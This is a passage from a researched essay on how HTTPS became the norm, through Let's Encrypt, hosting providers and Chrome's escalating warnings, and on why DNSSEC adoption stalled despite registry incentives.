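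Many owners of small sites never ran an ACME client themselves, because they rented space from a hosting company that controlled the server. Before Let's Encrypt, hosts often offered no way to turn on HTTPS, or expected customers to upload a certificate bought elsewhere. By 2019 about 200 hosts, including Squarespace, WordPress and OVH, had built Let's Encrypt into their systems. Each of these hosts could then turn on HTTPS for all its customers without asking them to do anything.

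Hosting companies brought Let's Encrypt certificates to many sites at once. In records from December 2018 and January 2019, half of the internet addresses that requested certificates used Certbot, but they covered only 11% of the domain names. Another 3% used cPanel, a control panel popular with hosting companies, and covered 49% of the names. Squarespace covered 5.2 million names from fewer than 50 addresses. The network behind the hosting brands Bluehost and HostGator alone had nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, or 27% of all the publicly reachable names that used them.

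These figures can exaggerate how many sites got HTTPS without their owners deciding anything. Half of all the names were on ten networks, but some were large clouds, such as Amazon's, where customers choose their own certificates. Aas and colleagues estimate that the largest providers that turned on HTTPS for every customer accounted for 34% of the names.

Content delivery networks, which pass a website's pages to visitors through their own servers, can also turn on HTTPS in bulk. Some, including Akamai, added automated support for Let's Encrypt, but a very large company can arrange certificates for its customers in other ways. Cloudflare handled 13.2 million of the HTTPS domains in the 2019 survey, and only 0.2% of these had Let's Encrypt certificates. Most hosts, by contrast, would have found it difficult or impossible to provide HTTPS to all their customers if they had to pay for each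 certificate.

### Who paid

Let's Encrypt cost little to run. *Let's Encrypt Has Issued a Billion Certificates* (Aas and Gran, 2020) reports that it served about 46 million websites in June 2017 with 11 full-time staff and an annual budget of $2.61 million. By February 2020 it served nearly 192 million with 13 staff and about $3.35 million. The annual budget per website fell from almost six cents to less than two.

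ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows the number of websites using Let's Encrypt rising from 492 million to 762 million in one year. Let's Encrypt attributes its recent growth essentially to the growth of the web. An increase of more than half seems too large for that to be the only cause, and some sites may have moved from other certificate authorities. Either way, this growth is no longer a good measure of HTTPS adoption, since most page loads already used HTTPS.

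Mozilla, EFF, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust backed Let's Encrypt at the start. In 2018 corporate sponsors provided 83% of the funding for ISRG, the nonprofit that runs it, while grants and large gifts provided 14% and other individual donors 3%. The sponsors were funding a public good, since their competitors could use the certificates without contributing.

For a large host, however, paying for a share of Let's Encrypt was much cheaper than buying certificates. OVH's network had 5.1 million domain names with Let's Encrypt certificates in 2019. Even at one dollar per name, buying certificates for them would have cost more than ISRG's whole 2018 budget of about $3 million. When the total cost is this low, a few firms can find it worthwhile to pay for everyone. Sponsors may also get some influence. ISRG's board includes representatives of major financial contributors, and its 2025 members included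 people from Cisco, Mozilla, OVHcloud and Amazon Web Services. ISRG's founders chose a nonprofit partly because it would have no owners and no profit motive, which they hoped would keep the service stable and trustworthy.

ISRG's funding has since become more varied. In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorships made up 40% of its income, grants 24% and contributions 23%. About half of its spending went to Let's Encrypt and the rest to other projects, administration and fundraising. In 2026 ISRG announced €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers. Let's Encrypt worries that its success could hurt its fundraising, because people who never have to think about certificates may not see why they should pay for them.

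### Certificates for fraudulent sites

The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that criminals use it too. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2019. Many had Let's Encrypt certificates, and critics wanted CAs to do more to stop phishing sites.

Aas and colleagues reply that a CA is poorly placed to judge a website's content. A certificate confirms the site's name, not its owner's honesty, and the content can change the day after the CA issues the certificate. The CA can also refuse or revoke certificates only for a whole domain. If one advertisement on one page of a news site carried malicious software, the CA would have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off the entire site. Let's Encrypt once checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, but stopped for these reasons. Browsers and search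 engines can check individual pages and warn people about a single page.

This is a good answer to the demand that CAs police content. It is less reassuring for people who thought the browser's padlock meant a site was honest, since free certificates made the padlock easier for criminals to get. But bringing back the fee would be a poor remedy, because a fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars will pay $69 more readily than someone with a hobby site. Browser makers addressed the misunderstanding more directly when they began labeling insecure sites instead of secure ones.

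### Shorter lifetimes and compulsory automation

Commercial certificates used to last one to three years. Let's Encrypt limited its own to 90 days from the start. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that this was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand if they had to. Let's Encrypt cared more about making HTTPS possible for everyone than about making everyone automate.

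The main reason for short lifetimes is that cancelling a certificate early doesn't work reliably. If someone steals a site's private key, the CA can revoke the certificate, but some programs never check for this. A short lifetime limits how long the thief can use it. Helme (2026), in *The First Reduction in Their History*, describes how long the change took. An industry vote to shorten lifetimes failed in 2019, and Apple then forced a limit of about one year in 2020. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on rules, approved a schedule for all publicly trusted CAs:

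| From | Longest lifetime allowed |
|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt is moving faster and will shorten its default certificate lifetime to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028. It will also accept an earlier proof of domain control for only 7 hours, down from 30 days.

Under the 47-day limit, someone who renews a certificate by hand once a year will have to do so about eight times a year, which is hardly practical for a company with hundreds of certificates. The limit adds work for site owners who have not automated renewal but barely affects those who have. This would have been a serious obstacle in 2015, when the tools were new. Now the tools are much better, and few sites can do without HTTPS.

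Automated renewal also needs care. Helme expects that many sites renew on a fixed schedule, typically every 60 days. That leaves four days to spare with a 64-day certificate, but a 45-day certificate would expire 15 days before the renewal. Helme recommends clients that support an addition to ACME through which the CA tells them when to renew. Let's Encrypt thought of this addition after an error in its own checks forced it to revoke about two million certificates in January 2022. In June 2025, Let's Encrypt also stopped emailing site owners reminders about expiring certificates, which removed a safeguard against missed renewals. *Ending Support for Expiration Notification Emails* (2025) gives the spread of reliable automation as one reason.

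There are already signs that automated renewal also makes it easier to move websites to stronger keys. In December 2026, after US officials urged a faster move to encryption that can resist quantum computers, Let's Encrypt asked the makers of all ACME clients to request stronger keys by default (*Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations*, 2026). It aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates in February 2027. Portnoy and Warren (2026) write in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* that EFF is preparing Certbot for the change for nearly 50 million domains. Many of their owners will be able to get the stronger keys through a software update and the next automatic renewal.

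## Changing the default: how browsers made HTTPS normal

Free certificates made HTTPS cheap, but many site owners still saw no reason to set it up. Google gave them one in 2014, when it began to favour secure sites in search results. Browsers added more by withholding new features from insecure sites and warning visitors that those sites were insecure. Since autumn 2026, Chrome has also asked users for permission before opening an insecure public site.

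The table shows how common HTTPS was at each step. The figures up to January 2017 are for Firefox and come from a timeline in Cloudflare's *HTTPS or bust* (2018). The later ones are Google's figures for Chrome and vary by device.

| Date | Step | Page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine ranks HTTPS sites slightly higher | 32% |
| April 2016 | Chrome 50 stops giving insecure pages the user's location | 40–45% |
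| January 2017 | Chrome 56 labels insecure pages "Not secure" if they ask for passwords or card numbers | 52% |
| October 2017 | Chrome 62 extends the label to pages where the user types anything, and to all insecure pages in Incognito mode | 64% on Android, over 75% on Mac |
| July 2018 | Chrome 68 labels every insecure page | 76% on Android, 85% on ChromeOS |
| 2021 | Chrome tries HTTPS first when the user types an address without "http" or "https" | About 95–99% |
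| October 2023 | Chrome tries HTTPS first for every page, including links to insecure addresses | Little changed |
| September–October 2026 | Chrome 154 asks before opening an insecure public site | Little changed |

### Ranking credit and restricted features

Google (2014) wrote that its ranking boost for HTTPS sites affected fewer than 1% of searches and counted for less than the quality of a site's content, though it might strengthen the boost later. In Cloudflare's timeline, HTTPS use rose only from 31.7% to 32.3% over the next four months, so the boost had no obvious immediate effect.

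Restricting features to HTTPS gave developers a more specific reason to switch. In February 2015 Google proposed to withdraw several features from insecure pages, including access to the user's location, camera and microphone. Mozilla announced two months later that it would eventually phase out insecure HTTP, and in January 2018 it limited all new web features to HTTPS. By then Chrome and Firefox already required HTTPS for service workers, scripts that let a website work offline. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) attributes the growth of HTTPS among top sites partly to demand for features such as service workers.

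Restricting a new feature to HTTPS breaks nothing, because no site uses the feature yet, but restricting an existing one, such as location, can break sites that already work. Felt and colleagues therefore recommend that browser makers first check how many ordinary sites use HTTPS by default. In early 2017, only 10% of the roughly one million sites they scanned did, so most developers who wanted a restricted feature would have had extra work.

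### Why Chrome did not warn about every page in 2014

Browsers used to warn users about sites with faulty certificates but not about sites with no encryption at all. In December 2014 the Chrome security team proposed to change this in *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, published on the website of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Under one version of the plan, browsers would mark insecure sites as "dubious" once more than 65% of web use was secure, and as "non-secure" above 75%. Above 85%, they would stop marking secure sites. Palmer (2014), who had posted the proposal, called these thresholds "numbers that I kind of made up" and asked for better ones.

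Engineers at Mozilla supported the goal but saw two difficulties. Gervase Markham pointed out that if only one browser showed the warning, its users might conclude that the site was fine in another browser, such as Firefox, and switch. He wanted browser makers to agree on common thresholds. Chew (2014) worried about how often people would see the warning. About 67% of page views in Firefox's test version were insecure. The New York Times then redirected even visitors who requested HTTPS to its insecure site, so its readers would have seen a warning on every visit and could have done nothing about it.

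Someone who opened 100 pages a day would have seen about 67 warnings, nearly all of them about pages that nobody had tampered with. People soon learn to ignore warnings like these, and may then ignore more serious ones too. In a later message, Chew suggested waiting until less than 5%, and ideally less than 1%, of page views were insecure. Until then, Chew preferred to pressure site owners through a public "wall of shame" and lower search rankings.

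*Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (Schechter, 2016) explains that people do not treat a missing "secure" icon as a warning, but also stop noticing warnings that appear too often. Chrome therefore started with the insecure pages where a warning mattered most, those that asked for passwords or card numbers. It then added pages where users typed anything else, and insecure pages in Incognito mode, where people expect more privacy. By the time Chrome labelled every insecure page in July 2018, only 15 to 24% of page loads on the platforms in the table were insecure.

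This was close to the 75% threshold that Palmer had suggested and far above Chew's limit of 5%. But the label was only a few grey words in the address bar, which users could ignore without losing any time. Google waited longer to introduce the more alarming version. Schechter (2018), in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, says that insecure pages had been too common for a strong red warning on all of them. From October 2018, Chrome turned the label red only when the user typed something into an insecure page.

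### How often would a warning appear?

Browser makers had to measure how much browsing was insecure before they could decide when to introduce a warning. Felt and colleagues, of Google, Mozilla and Cisco, found that the result depended heavily on what they counted.

"Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web" combined three kinds of data. The first was usage statistics from Chrome, covering billions of page loads, and from the 0.7% of ordinary Firefox users who had agreed to share theirs. The second was scans that checked which websites supported HTTPS. The third was traffic at one connection point on a Japanese network.

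The share of page loads that are secure depends partly on how people browse. Suppose two people search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and open the same nine insecure results. One opens each result in a new tab, so one of ten page loads is secure. The other returns to Google after each result, so about half are secure, even though both people have seen the same websites. To avoid this problem, Felt and colleagues also measured how long each page was on the screen. They separately counted moves within a page, as when Facebook replaces the content without loading a new page. The table shows some of their results for Chrome in February 2017.

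| Country and system | Page loads | Page loads and moves within pages | Time on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Windows | 63% | 77% | 76% |
| United States, Android | 57% | 63% | 55% |
| India, Windows | 58% | 74% | 70% |
| Japan, Windows | 36% | 55% | 52% |
| Japan, Android | 26% | 32% | 24% |

Felt and colleagues recommend counting page loads for a warning that appears once, and measuring browsing time for a label that stays on the screen. A label on every insecure page would have been visible for 24% of Americans' browsing time on Windows, but 76% of Japanese users' browsing time on Android. National income did not explain low use of HTTPS, since India used HTTPS more than Germany on every measure.

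The scans showed a wide gap between popular sites and the rest. Of 100 top sites not owned by Google, 54% supported HTTPS and 44% used it by default. Of about a million sites on a broader list, 40% supported it and 10% used it by default. Among all the servers that answered a scan of the internet, including home devices and abandoned sites, only 10% supported it. Because people spend so much of their time on a few large sites, HTTPS was already normal for desktop users but still rare among websites. HTTPS was less common in Android browsing, probably because people used apps for Facebook and Google Search and visited mostly smaller sites in the browser.

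Felt and colleagues predicted that nearly all top sites would use HTTPS within a year and a half, and that smaller sites would need five more years unless a tool or hosting service brought a breakthrough. The forecast for top sites was a little optimistic. Seventeen months later, 83 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018).

### From labels to permission

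Chrome's next changes to its defaults required nothing from users. Until 2021, when someone typed "example.com", Chrome tried HTTP first. That year it began trying HTTPS first, and in July Google announced an optional mode that asked before opening any insecure site, according to Neowin's *Google says Chrome is about to get a lot more secure*. *Intent to Ship* (Thompson, 2023) proposed that Chrome try HTTPS for every page, even if the user clicked a link to an insecure address, and quickly fall back to HTTP if that failed. All users had this feature by 16 October 2023, according to Vumetric's *Google Chrome now auto-upgrades to secure connections for all users* (2023).

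Automatic upgrading helps when a site supports HTTPS but old links still lead to its insecure version. It is weak against an active attacker, who can block the secure connection and wait for the browser to fall back to HTTP. To prevent this, the browser has to stop before it makes the insecure connection.

Google also took this step gradually. In the Chromium Blog post *Towards HTTPS by default* (2023), it planned to ask first in Incognito mode, and was considering doing the same for sites that a user normally reached over HTTPS and for people who hardly ever used HTTP. It had earlier limited warnings to certain pages, and now it was also choosing users who would rarely see one.

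In 2025 Google tested the warning on a small share of Chrome 141 users. Thompson and colleagues report that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. Chrome did not repeat the warning for sites that a user visited regularly, so most insecure page loads did not trigger it. Google planned to turn on the warning in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection against dangerous sites, and in October for everyone else, with Chrome 154.

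It did so more or less on schedule. The desktop release, with the prompt on by default, came out on 22 September, according to the Japanese software news report *「Google Chrome 154」が公開* (窓の杜, 2026). On 21 October Google confirmed that it had extended the prompt to all users. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the "Not secure" label was no longer enough. People can overlook it, and it never appears when an insecure address immediately redirects to a secure one. Above all, it appears only after the browser has connected, by which time an attacker may already have read or changed the data.

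Early results suggest that few people see the prompt often. Nearly 95% of desktop users see none in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more, according to Google figures in Pogorelec (2026), *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*. Phone users see it even less often. Once a user has allowed a site, Chrome asks again only if they stay away from it for at least two weeks. Users can also continue past the prompt or turn the feature off. Google says that Chrome is the first browser to do this by default for everyone, so Markham's worry about acting alone still applies in principle, but few users would change browsers over a prompt they almost never see.

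### The pages that remain insecure

Most of the remaining insecure page loads are on private sites, such as a company's internal pages or the settings page of a home router. Thompson and colleagues found that 84% of page loads on Linux used HTTPS in 2025, or nearly 97% excluding private sites. Excluding private sites also raised the Windows share from 95% to 98%, and the share on Android and Mac was over 99% without them.

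A free certificate cannot easily solve this problem, because millions of home networks use the address 192.168.0.1 for different devices and it has no single owner for a CA to check. Chrome's new prompt skips such addresses by default. The risk there is also smaller, since an attacker has to be on the same local network.

Some public sites also had a technical reason to stay insecure. A router maker might offer a public setup page that sends commands to the device in the customer's home. Browsers blocked HTTPS pages from contacting the insecure device, so the maker had to leave the setup page insecure too. Chrome now lets users allow an HTTPS page to contact local devices.

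Other companies had paid no attention. Many of their insecure addresses only redirected visitors to a secure page, so neither the visitors nor the company noticed a problem. Before the 2026 change, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most insecure page loads and found that switching to HTTPS was often not especially hard.

Now that nearly every public site depends on HTTPS, browser makers can also impose new requirements quickly. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting CAs' P-256 signing keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027 as part of the move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Sites whose certificates depend on such a key will have to replace them, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Site owners have a little over three months to do this, whereas the first warning about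 insecure password pages took more than two years to go from proposal to release.

### Padlocks and company names

For many years browsers marked secure sites with a padlock, and users had to notice when it was missing. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), which the Chromium proposal cites, tested this on 67 bank customers. Stuart Schechter and colleagues asked them to log in to a bank's website and then removed the signs of HTTPS, and nobody withheld a password. People may be less careful in a laboratory than at home, but the setting alone is unlikely to explain such a uniform result.

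Google tried to design clearer icons. For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), Felt and a different group of colleagues surveyed 1,329 people about Chrome's existing icons, then tested forty icons and accompanying texts on thousands of others. They chose three combinations, including one labelled "Not secure", and Chrome adopted them.

The padlock was still unclear after the redesign. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants correctly understood what it meant, the Chromium Blog reported in 2023. When Google showed people an imaginary online shop, they looked at the padlock to judge whether the shop was trustworthy, even though almost all phishing sites had one by then. The FBI had already advised in 2019, "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon", as quoted in iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

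Companies could also pay for a certificate with a stricter identity check, and browsers then showed the company's verified name beside the address. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), by another group of Google researchers, tested whether this helped. In a large experiment with real Chrome users, removing the name left most measures of behaviour unchanged. The researchers also surveyed people about login pages, and none of 14 variations in how browsers display company names and web addresses significantly improved people's understanding of whose page it was or whether it was secure. This is strong evidence against the identity mark that companies were paying for, though it doesn't prove that every possible one would fail. Google moved the name out of Chrome's address bar later in 2019.

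In September 2023, Chrome 117 replaced the padlock with an icon of two sliders. According to Chrome Unboxed, Google chose the new icon because it does not suggest that a site is trustworthy, it looks more clickable, and people already associate it with settings. The padlock had been useful when HTTPS was rare, but it became less informative once nearly every site had one.

People thus fail to notice when a mark of approval is missing, and they overestimate what it guarantees when it is present. A warning avoids the first problem because it appears when there is danger. But a browser can only warn about every unmarked page once unmarked pages are rare, so the padlock came first and the general warning later. C2PA's proposed image badge is also a mark of approval, and most images do not carry it.

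Users often missed even the "Not secure" label, but it could still influence site owners, who had much more reason to care about it. Google's 2018 announcement gave influencing site owners as one of the label's purposes. Cloudflare found that 56.6% of desktop requests on its network came from Chrome in early 2018, so a shop owner who read about the coming label could expect it to appear for more than half of desktop visitors.

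### What caused the growth?

The four common explanations for the spread of HTTPS are the surveillance disclosures of 2013, free certificates, browser pressure and the decisions of a few large sites.

In 2013 Edward Snowden released documents showing that the US National Security Agency collected unencrypted internet traffic. The share of Firefox page loads using HTTPS rose from about 25% in the second half of that year to almost 32% by August 2014. Netimperative reports that Yahoo moved its users to secure servers in March 2014. The disclosures probably sped up a movement that already existed. Gmail had used HTTPS by default since 2010, Twitter had announced its switch in 2012, and the two projects that became Let's Encrypt were under way by 2012. The disclosures also influenced the engineers who planned the warnings. The Chromium proposal cites government surveillance, along with internet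 providers that tracked customers or inserted advertisements into web pages.

Large sites account for much of the rise in page loads. Of the top 100 sites, 37 used HTTPS by default in autumn 2016, 71 did a year later (Schechter, 2017, *Say “yes” to HTTPS*), and 81 did by February 2018 (Schechter, 2018, *A secure web is here to stay*). In Japan, where Rakuten, Yahoo Japan and other large sites made major moves towards HTTPS in 2017, the HTTPS share in Chrome on Windows rose from 31% to 55% in a year. Over the same period, it rose by 16 percentage points in Brazil and 14 in the United States. If Japan had only matched the American increase, it would have reached 45%, so the local sites may explain roughly ten points of the rise. This comparison is crude, since Japan also had more room to grow.

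Still, the switch by large sites explains how the share of page loads using HTTPS rose, but not why those sites switched. Their owners could afford certificates, so price probably hadn't held them back. Felt and colleagues point to public demand and HTTPS-only features as reasons for top sites, and to Let's Encrypt and hosting platforms for small ones. Let's Encrypt's own data fits this division. By 2019, Let's Encrypt provided certificates for most domain names with HTTPS, but for only a small share of secure connections.

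The timing of the warnings might be a better test. The next table shows how fast HTTPS grew between events, based on Cloudflare's Firefox figures.

| Period | HTTPS share | Points per month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 to December 2015, when Let's Encrypt opened | 31.7% to 39.5% | 0.5 |
| December 2015 to June 2016 | 39.5% to 45.0% | 0.9 |
| June to September 2016, when Google announced the first warnings | 45.0% to 44.8% | −0.1 |
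| September 2016 to January 2017, when the first warnings began | 44.8% to 51.9% | 1.5 |
| January 2017 to February 2018 | 51.9% to 69.7% | 1.5 |

Growth became much faster after Google's announcement in September 2016, but did not speed up again when the warnings began. Site owners may have acted early to avoid the label. But some of the autumn growth could be a seasonal recovery, because it followed a flat summer and Felt and colleagues found that HTTPS use dips during holidays, when people visit fewer work and school sites. If the summer and autumn are combined, growth averages 0.9 points a month, the same as in the months after Let's Encrypt opened, and does not accelerate until the warnings appear. The data therefore do not settle whether growth accelerated after the announcement or only once the warnings began.

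The effect of the browsers' changes is hard to isolate because so much else happened at the same time. In June 2016 Apple announced that apps would have to use secure connections. The US government was moving its own sites to HTTPS, and hosting companies were adding free certificates throughout the period. Cloudflare and Google, which supply much of this evidence, both campaigned for HTTPS and had a commercial interest in a web that people felt safe using.

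Comparing the pages Chrome labelled with pages in general gives somewhat better evidence that the warnings mattered. Google's *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* (2017) reports that insecure pages with password or card forms fell by 23% as a share of desktop page visits in the three months after Chrome began labelling them. In Firefox, the insecure share of all page loads fell from 48.1% to 43.7% over the same months, or by about 9%. The labelled pages declined more than twice as fast. But the two figures come from different browsers, and sites that handle passwords had other reasons to switch. A site could also avoid the label by moving its login form to a separate secure page and leaving the rest of the site unchanged.

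The causes also depended on each other. When people objected to Chrome's plan because certificates were expensive and hard to install, the Chrome team could answer that Let's Encrypt and others offered them free and automatically. Without free certificates, hobby sites would have had to pay to avoid the label, and Google might have found it much harder to introduce. Free certificates alone would probably not have persuaded many owners who had no other reason to switch. No one ran an experiment to separate the two effects by showing warnings on some sites but not on similar ones. Google's 2025 trial did have a randomly chosen group of users, but it measured how many warnings they saw and could not show how many more sites would adopt HTTPS once every Chrome user saw them.

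## When adopters bear the risk: why DNSSEC stalled

A website owner can set up HTTPS alone, and browsers then treat the site better. A domain owner who turns on DNSSEC may need help from three other organisations and risks taking the domain offline with every key change. When DNSSEC works, neither the owner nor visitors notice any difference.

### Four parties to a key change

Each parent domain confirms its children's keys by publishing a DS (delegation signer) record, which contains a hash of the child's public key. To check an answer about example.de, a resolver starts with the root's key and goes through four steps:

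1. It verifies the root's signature on the DS record for .de.
2. It fetches .de's public key and checks that the key matches that DS record.
3. It uses .de's key to verify the DS record for example.de.
4. It fetches example.de's key, compares it with the DS record, and uses it to verify the address.

If any link breaks, everything below it fails too, as Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, in *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, explain.

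Most domains use two keys. A zone signing key signs the records, and a key signing key signs the zone signing key. The parent's DS record confirms the key signing key. Lewis traces this arrangement to early workshops, where parents were often slow to update their records. An operator can replace the zone signing key without involving the parent, but has twice as many keys to manage. Replacing the key signing key still requires a new DS record.

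That change can involve four parties. The owner decides to use DNSSEC, and a DNS operator holds the keys and signs the records. The registrar, which sold the domain name, passes the DS record to the registry, which publishes it. If the registrar also runs the owner's DNS, it can do most of this itself. Otherwise the owner often has to copy the DS details from the DNS operator to the registrar.

Many registrars did not help domain owners deploy DNSSEC. *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017) found that only 1% of .com, .org and .net domains had set it up correctly. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) restates their finding that 11 of the top 20 registrars supported DNSSEC. Eight of those accepted DS records through a website and three by insecure email, so an attacker could have forged an email to replace the owner's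 key with their own.

### How a key change took Albania offline

Changing a key safely takes time because resolvers store old records for hours or days. Under one common method, the operator publishes the new key alongside the old one and signs with both. Once the old stored records have expired, the parent replaces the DS record. The operator then waits for stored copies of the old DS record to expire before removing the old key.

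On 3 July 2026, Albania's communications authority replaced the DNSSEC key for .al, the country's top-level domain, and removed the old one too early. The table is based on the account by Cloudflare, which runs the public resolver 1.1.1.1.

| Time (UTC) | Operator's action | Key in .al | DS record in the root | Result at checking resolvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 14:15 | None | Old | For the old key | Works |
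| About 14:15 | Replaces the old key | New | For the old key | Fails |
| About 17:00 | Removes the new key | None | For the old key | Fails |
| About 19:15 | Removes the DS record | None | None | Works, without DNSSEC |

After 14:15, the key that resolvers fetched for .al did not match the DS record. A resolver could not tell this mismatch from an attack, so it had to return an error. In *Urgent*, a message to other DNS engineers, Dichelle (2026) reported that one .al website had become unreachable through the resolvers of Cloudflare, Google and Quad9. When Dichelle told Cloudflare's resolver to skip the check, it returned the address as usual. The website's own records were fine, and people whose resolvers did not check signatures could still reach it.

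Cloudflare tried to contact the operator, but the operator's email addresses also ended in .al. After three hours, Cloudflare stopped checking signatures for .al. This restored access but left Cloudflare's users open to forged answers. The operator later fixed the failure by turning DNSSEC off. When Cloudflare published its account that month, .al was still unsigned, so no domain under it could use DNSSEC.

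### Germany's outage reached unsigned domains

Two months earlier, a more experienced operator had also failed: DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de. Its new signing system should have created one key pair and copied it to three hardware devices. Instead, the system created a different pair on each device, and DENIC published only one of the public keys, so resolvers could verify only about a third of the signatures. DENIC's *Analysis of the DNS outage on 5 May 2026* (2026) says that the system had been tested and audited externally, but the tests did not fully cover the faulty code. Monitoring tools detected the bad signatures, but the alerts did not lead to action in time. The disruption began at 21:57 local time and ended by 01:15, according to DENIC's *Technical issue with .de domains resolved* (2026).

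Even domains that had never used DNSSEC became unreachable. For an unsigned domain, the registry provides signed proof that no DS record exists. Without this proof, an attacker could pass off a signed domain as unsigned and avoid the signature check. During the outage, many of these proofs had invalid signatures, so resolvers rejected them.

Cloudflare and other large resolver operators stopped checking DNSSEC signatures for .de to restore access. Neuteboom and colleagues argue that this was justified because everyone knew about the fault and no user would have preferred an error message. Such outages give internet providers a reason not to check signatures at all, since a provider that checks gets complaints about mistakes it did not make.

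DNS also fails without DNSSEC. Roy Arends of ICANN, in CircleID's *The Excruciating Slow Rise of DNSSEC*, recalls whole countries going offline for two or three days for reasons unrelated to DNSSEC. He also criticises a much-cited website that lists DNSSEC outages without explaining their causes and leaves out all other DNS failures. Such a list cannot show that DNSSEC makes the system less reliable overall. But a domain owner is deciding only about their own domain, and leaving DNSSEC off avoids the risk of a botched key change there.

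### Signed domains, checking resolvers and protected lookups

The share of users whose resolvers check DNSSEC signatures is often confused with the share of domains that have a signed delegation, meaning a DS record in the parent domain. In 2025, the first was about 36% and the second about 7%, according to APNIC. One company can sharply raise the first figure by changing a setting, but this doesn't sign any domains. When the Dutch provider KPN turned on checking for all its customers, it covered 30 to 40% of Dutch internet users at once, according to *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, from the .nl registry SIDN.

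Multiplying the two figures gives 0.36 × 0.07, or about 2.5% of lookups, but this would be right only if people visited all domains equally often. Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, made a better estimate in *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (APNIC, 2024). About 9.4% of the million most popular domains had valid signatures, but only 3.2% of queries to Cloudflare's resolver were for signed domains. The main domains of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and TikTok were all unsigned. With a third of users behind resolvers that check signatures, Huston put actual use at around 1%.

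Cloudflare's own measure is lower still. The table gives its data for 1.1.1.1, as compiled in TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026).

| Share of queries to 1.1.1.1 | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For signed domains | 8.08% | 8.11% | 9.90% |
| From devices or programs that request DNSSEC data | 12.33% | 11.43% | 10.80% |
| Encrypted on the way to the resolver | 11.64% | 12.08% | 12.88% |
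| Protected end to end | 0.369% | 0.596% | 0.573% |

Cloudflare's resolver checks signatures by default, so missing checks cannot explain the last row. Cloudflare Radar, the company's statistics site, counts a query as protected end to end only if the domain is signed and the user's device or program either encrypted the query or requested DNSSEC data. Without either, someone between the user and the resolver could change the answer after the resolver had checked it. Most devices do neither by default. *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights* (Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reported that nearly 90% of queries came without a request for DNSSEC data.

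Even this does not explain the whole gap. In the third quarter of 2026, at least 12.88% of queries were encrypted or requested DNSSEC data. If these queries had been for signed domains as often as the rest, at least 0.1288 × 0.0990, or 1.3%, would have been protected end to end. The actual share was less than half that, so users with a protected connection to the resolver mostly visited unsigned domains.

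The data have some weaknesses. TechnologyChecker suspects that the recent rise in queries for signed domains comes mostly from a change in how Cloudflare classifies answers, but the second-quarter figures lead to the same conclusion. In 2025 the data also left out encrypted queries from Firefox and some other large platforms, so the true share may be higher. 1.1.1.1 users also may not be typical.

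### Paying registrars to sign

Some countries did get most of their domains signed, and nearly all of the leaders paid registrars to do it.

| Domain | What the registry offered | Share of domains signed |
|---|---|---|
| .nl (Netherlands) | Lower fees for signed domains | 62% in 2024 |
| .cz (Czech Republic) | Rebates, free training and help with marketing | 17% in 2011, later over 50% |
| .se (Sweden) | 10 kronor ($1.10) off per correctly signed domain each year | Over 50% |
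| .no (Norway) | 10% off fees for signed domains in the first two years, and free training | Over 50% |
| .com | No comparable scheme | About 5% in 2024 |

The early Czech figure comes from CircleID (2011), and the 2024 figures from SIDN's *None of the biggest internet services are DNSSEC-enabled*.

The countries differ in other ways, so the table alone does not prove that the financial incentives worked. The Dutch, Swedish and Czech registries had helped to develop DNSSEC or its software. Norway's registry, Norid, also told registrars that they could sign customers' domains without asking first. The behaviour of individual registrars is better evidence. APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017) describes how Loopia in Sweden and KPN in the Netherlands published keys and signatures for all their customers' domains. Both companies clearly had the technical ability, but Loopia uploaded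 DS records only for .se and KPN only for .nl, where they earned a discount. Resolvers treat a domain without a DS record as unsigned, so most of the work on the other domains was wasted.

Payments sometimes had wider effects. When the Dutch registrar TransIP turned on DNSSEC to earn the .nl discount, the number of signed .com and .eu domains rose too. In Norway, the share of signed domains rose within months and stayed up after the discounts ended, as one would expect if most of the cost was initial setup. Very few companies had to be persuaded, since ten registrars held 98.4% of Norway's signed domains in September 2018.

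The quality of the signing is less clear. Earlier measurements of signed domains in general had found weak keys, weak algorithms and many missing DS records. Sweden's discount addressed the missing records by applying only to correctly signed domains. SIDN says the high share of signed domains in .nl has not caused problems. This is plausible, because nearly 60% of queries to .nl's servers come from resolvers that check signatures, so widespread errors would be hard to miss. But weak keys and keys that are never replaced cause no errors, so a registry that wants strong keys as well as working signatures has to make strong keys a condition of the discount.

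### Why browsers never relied on it

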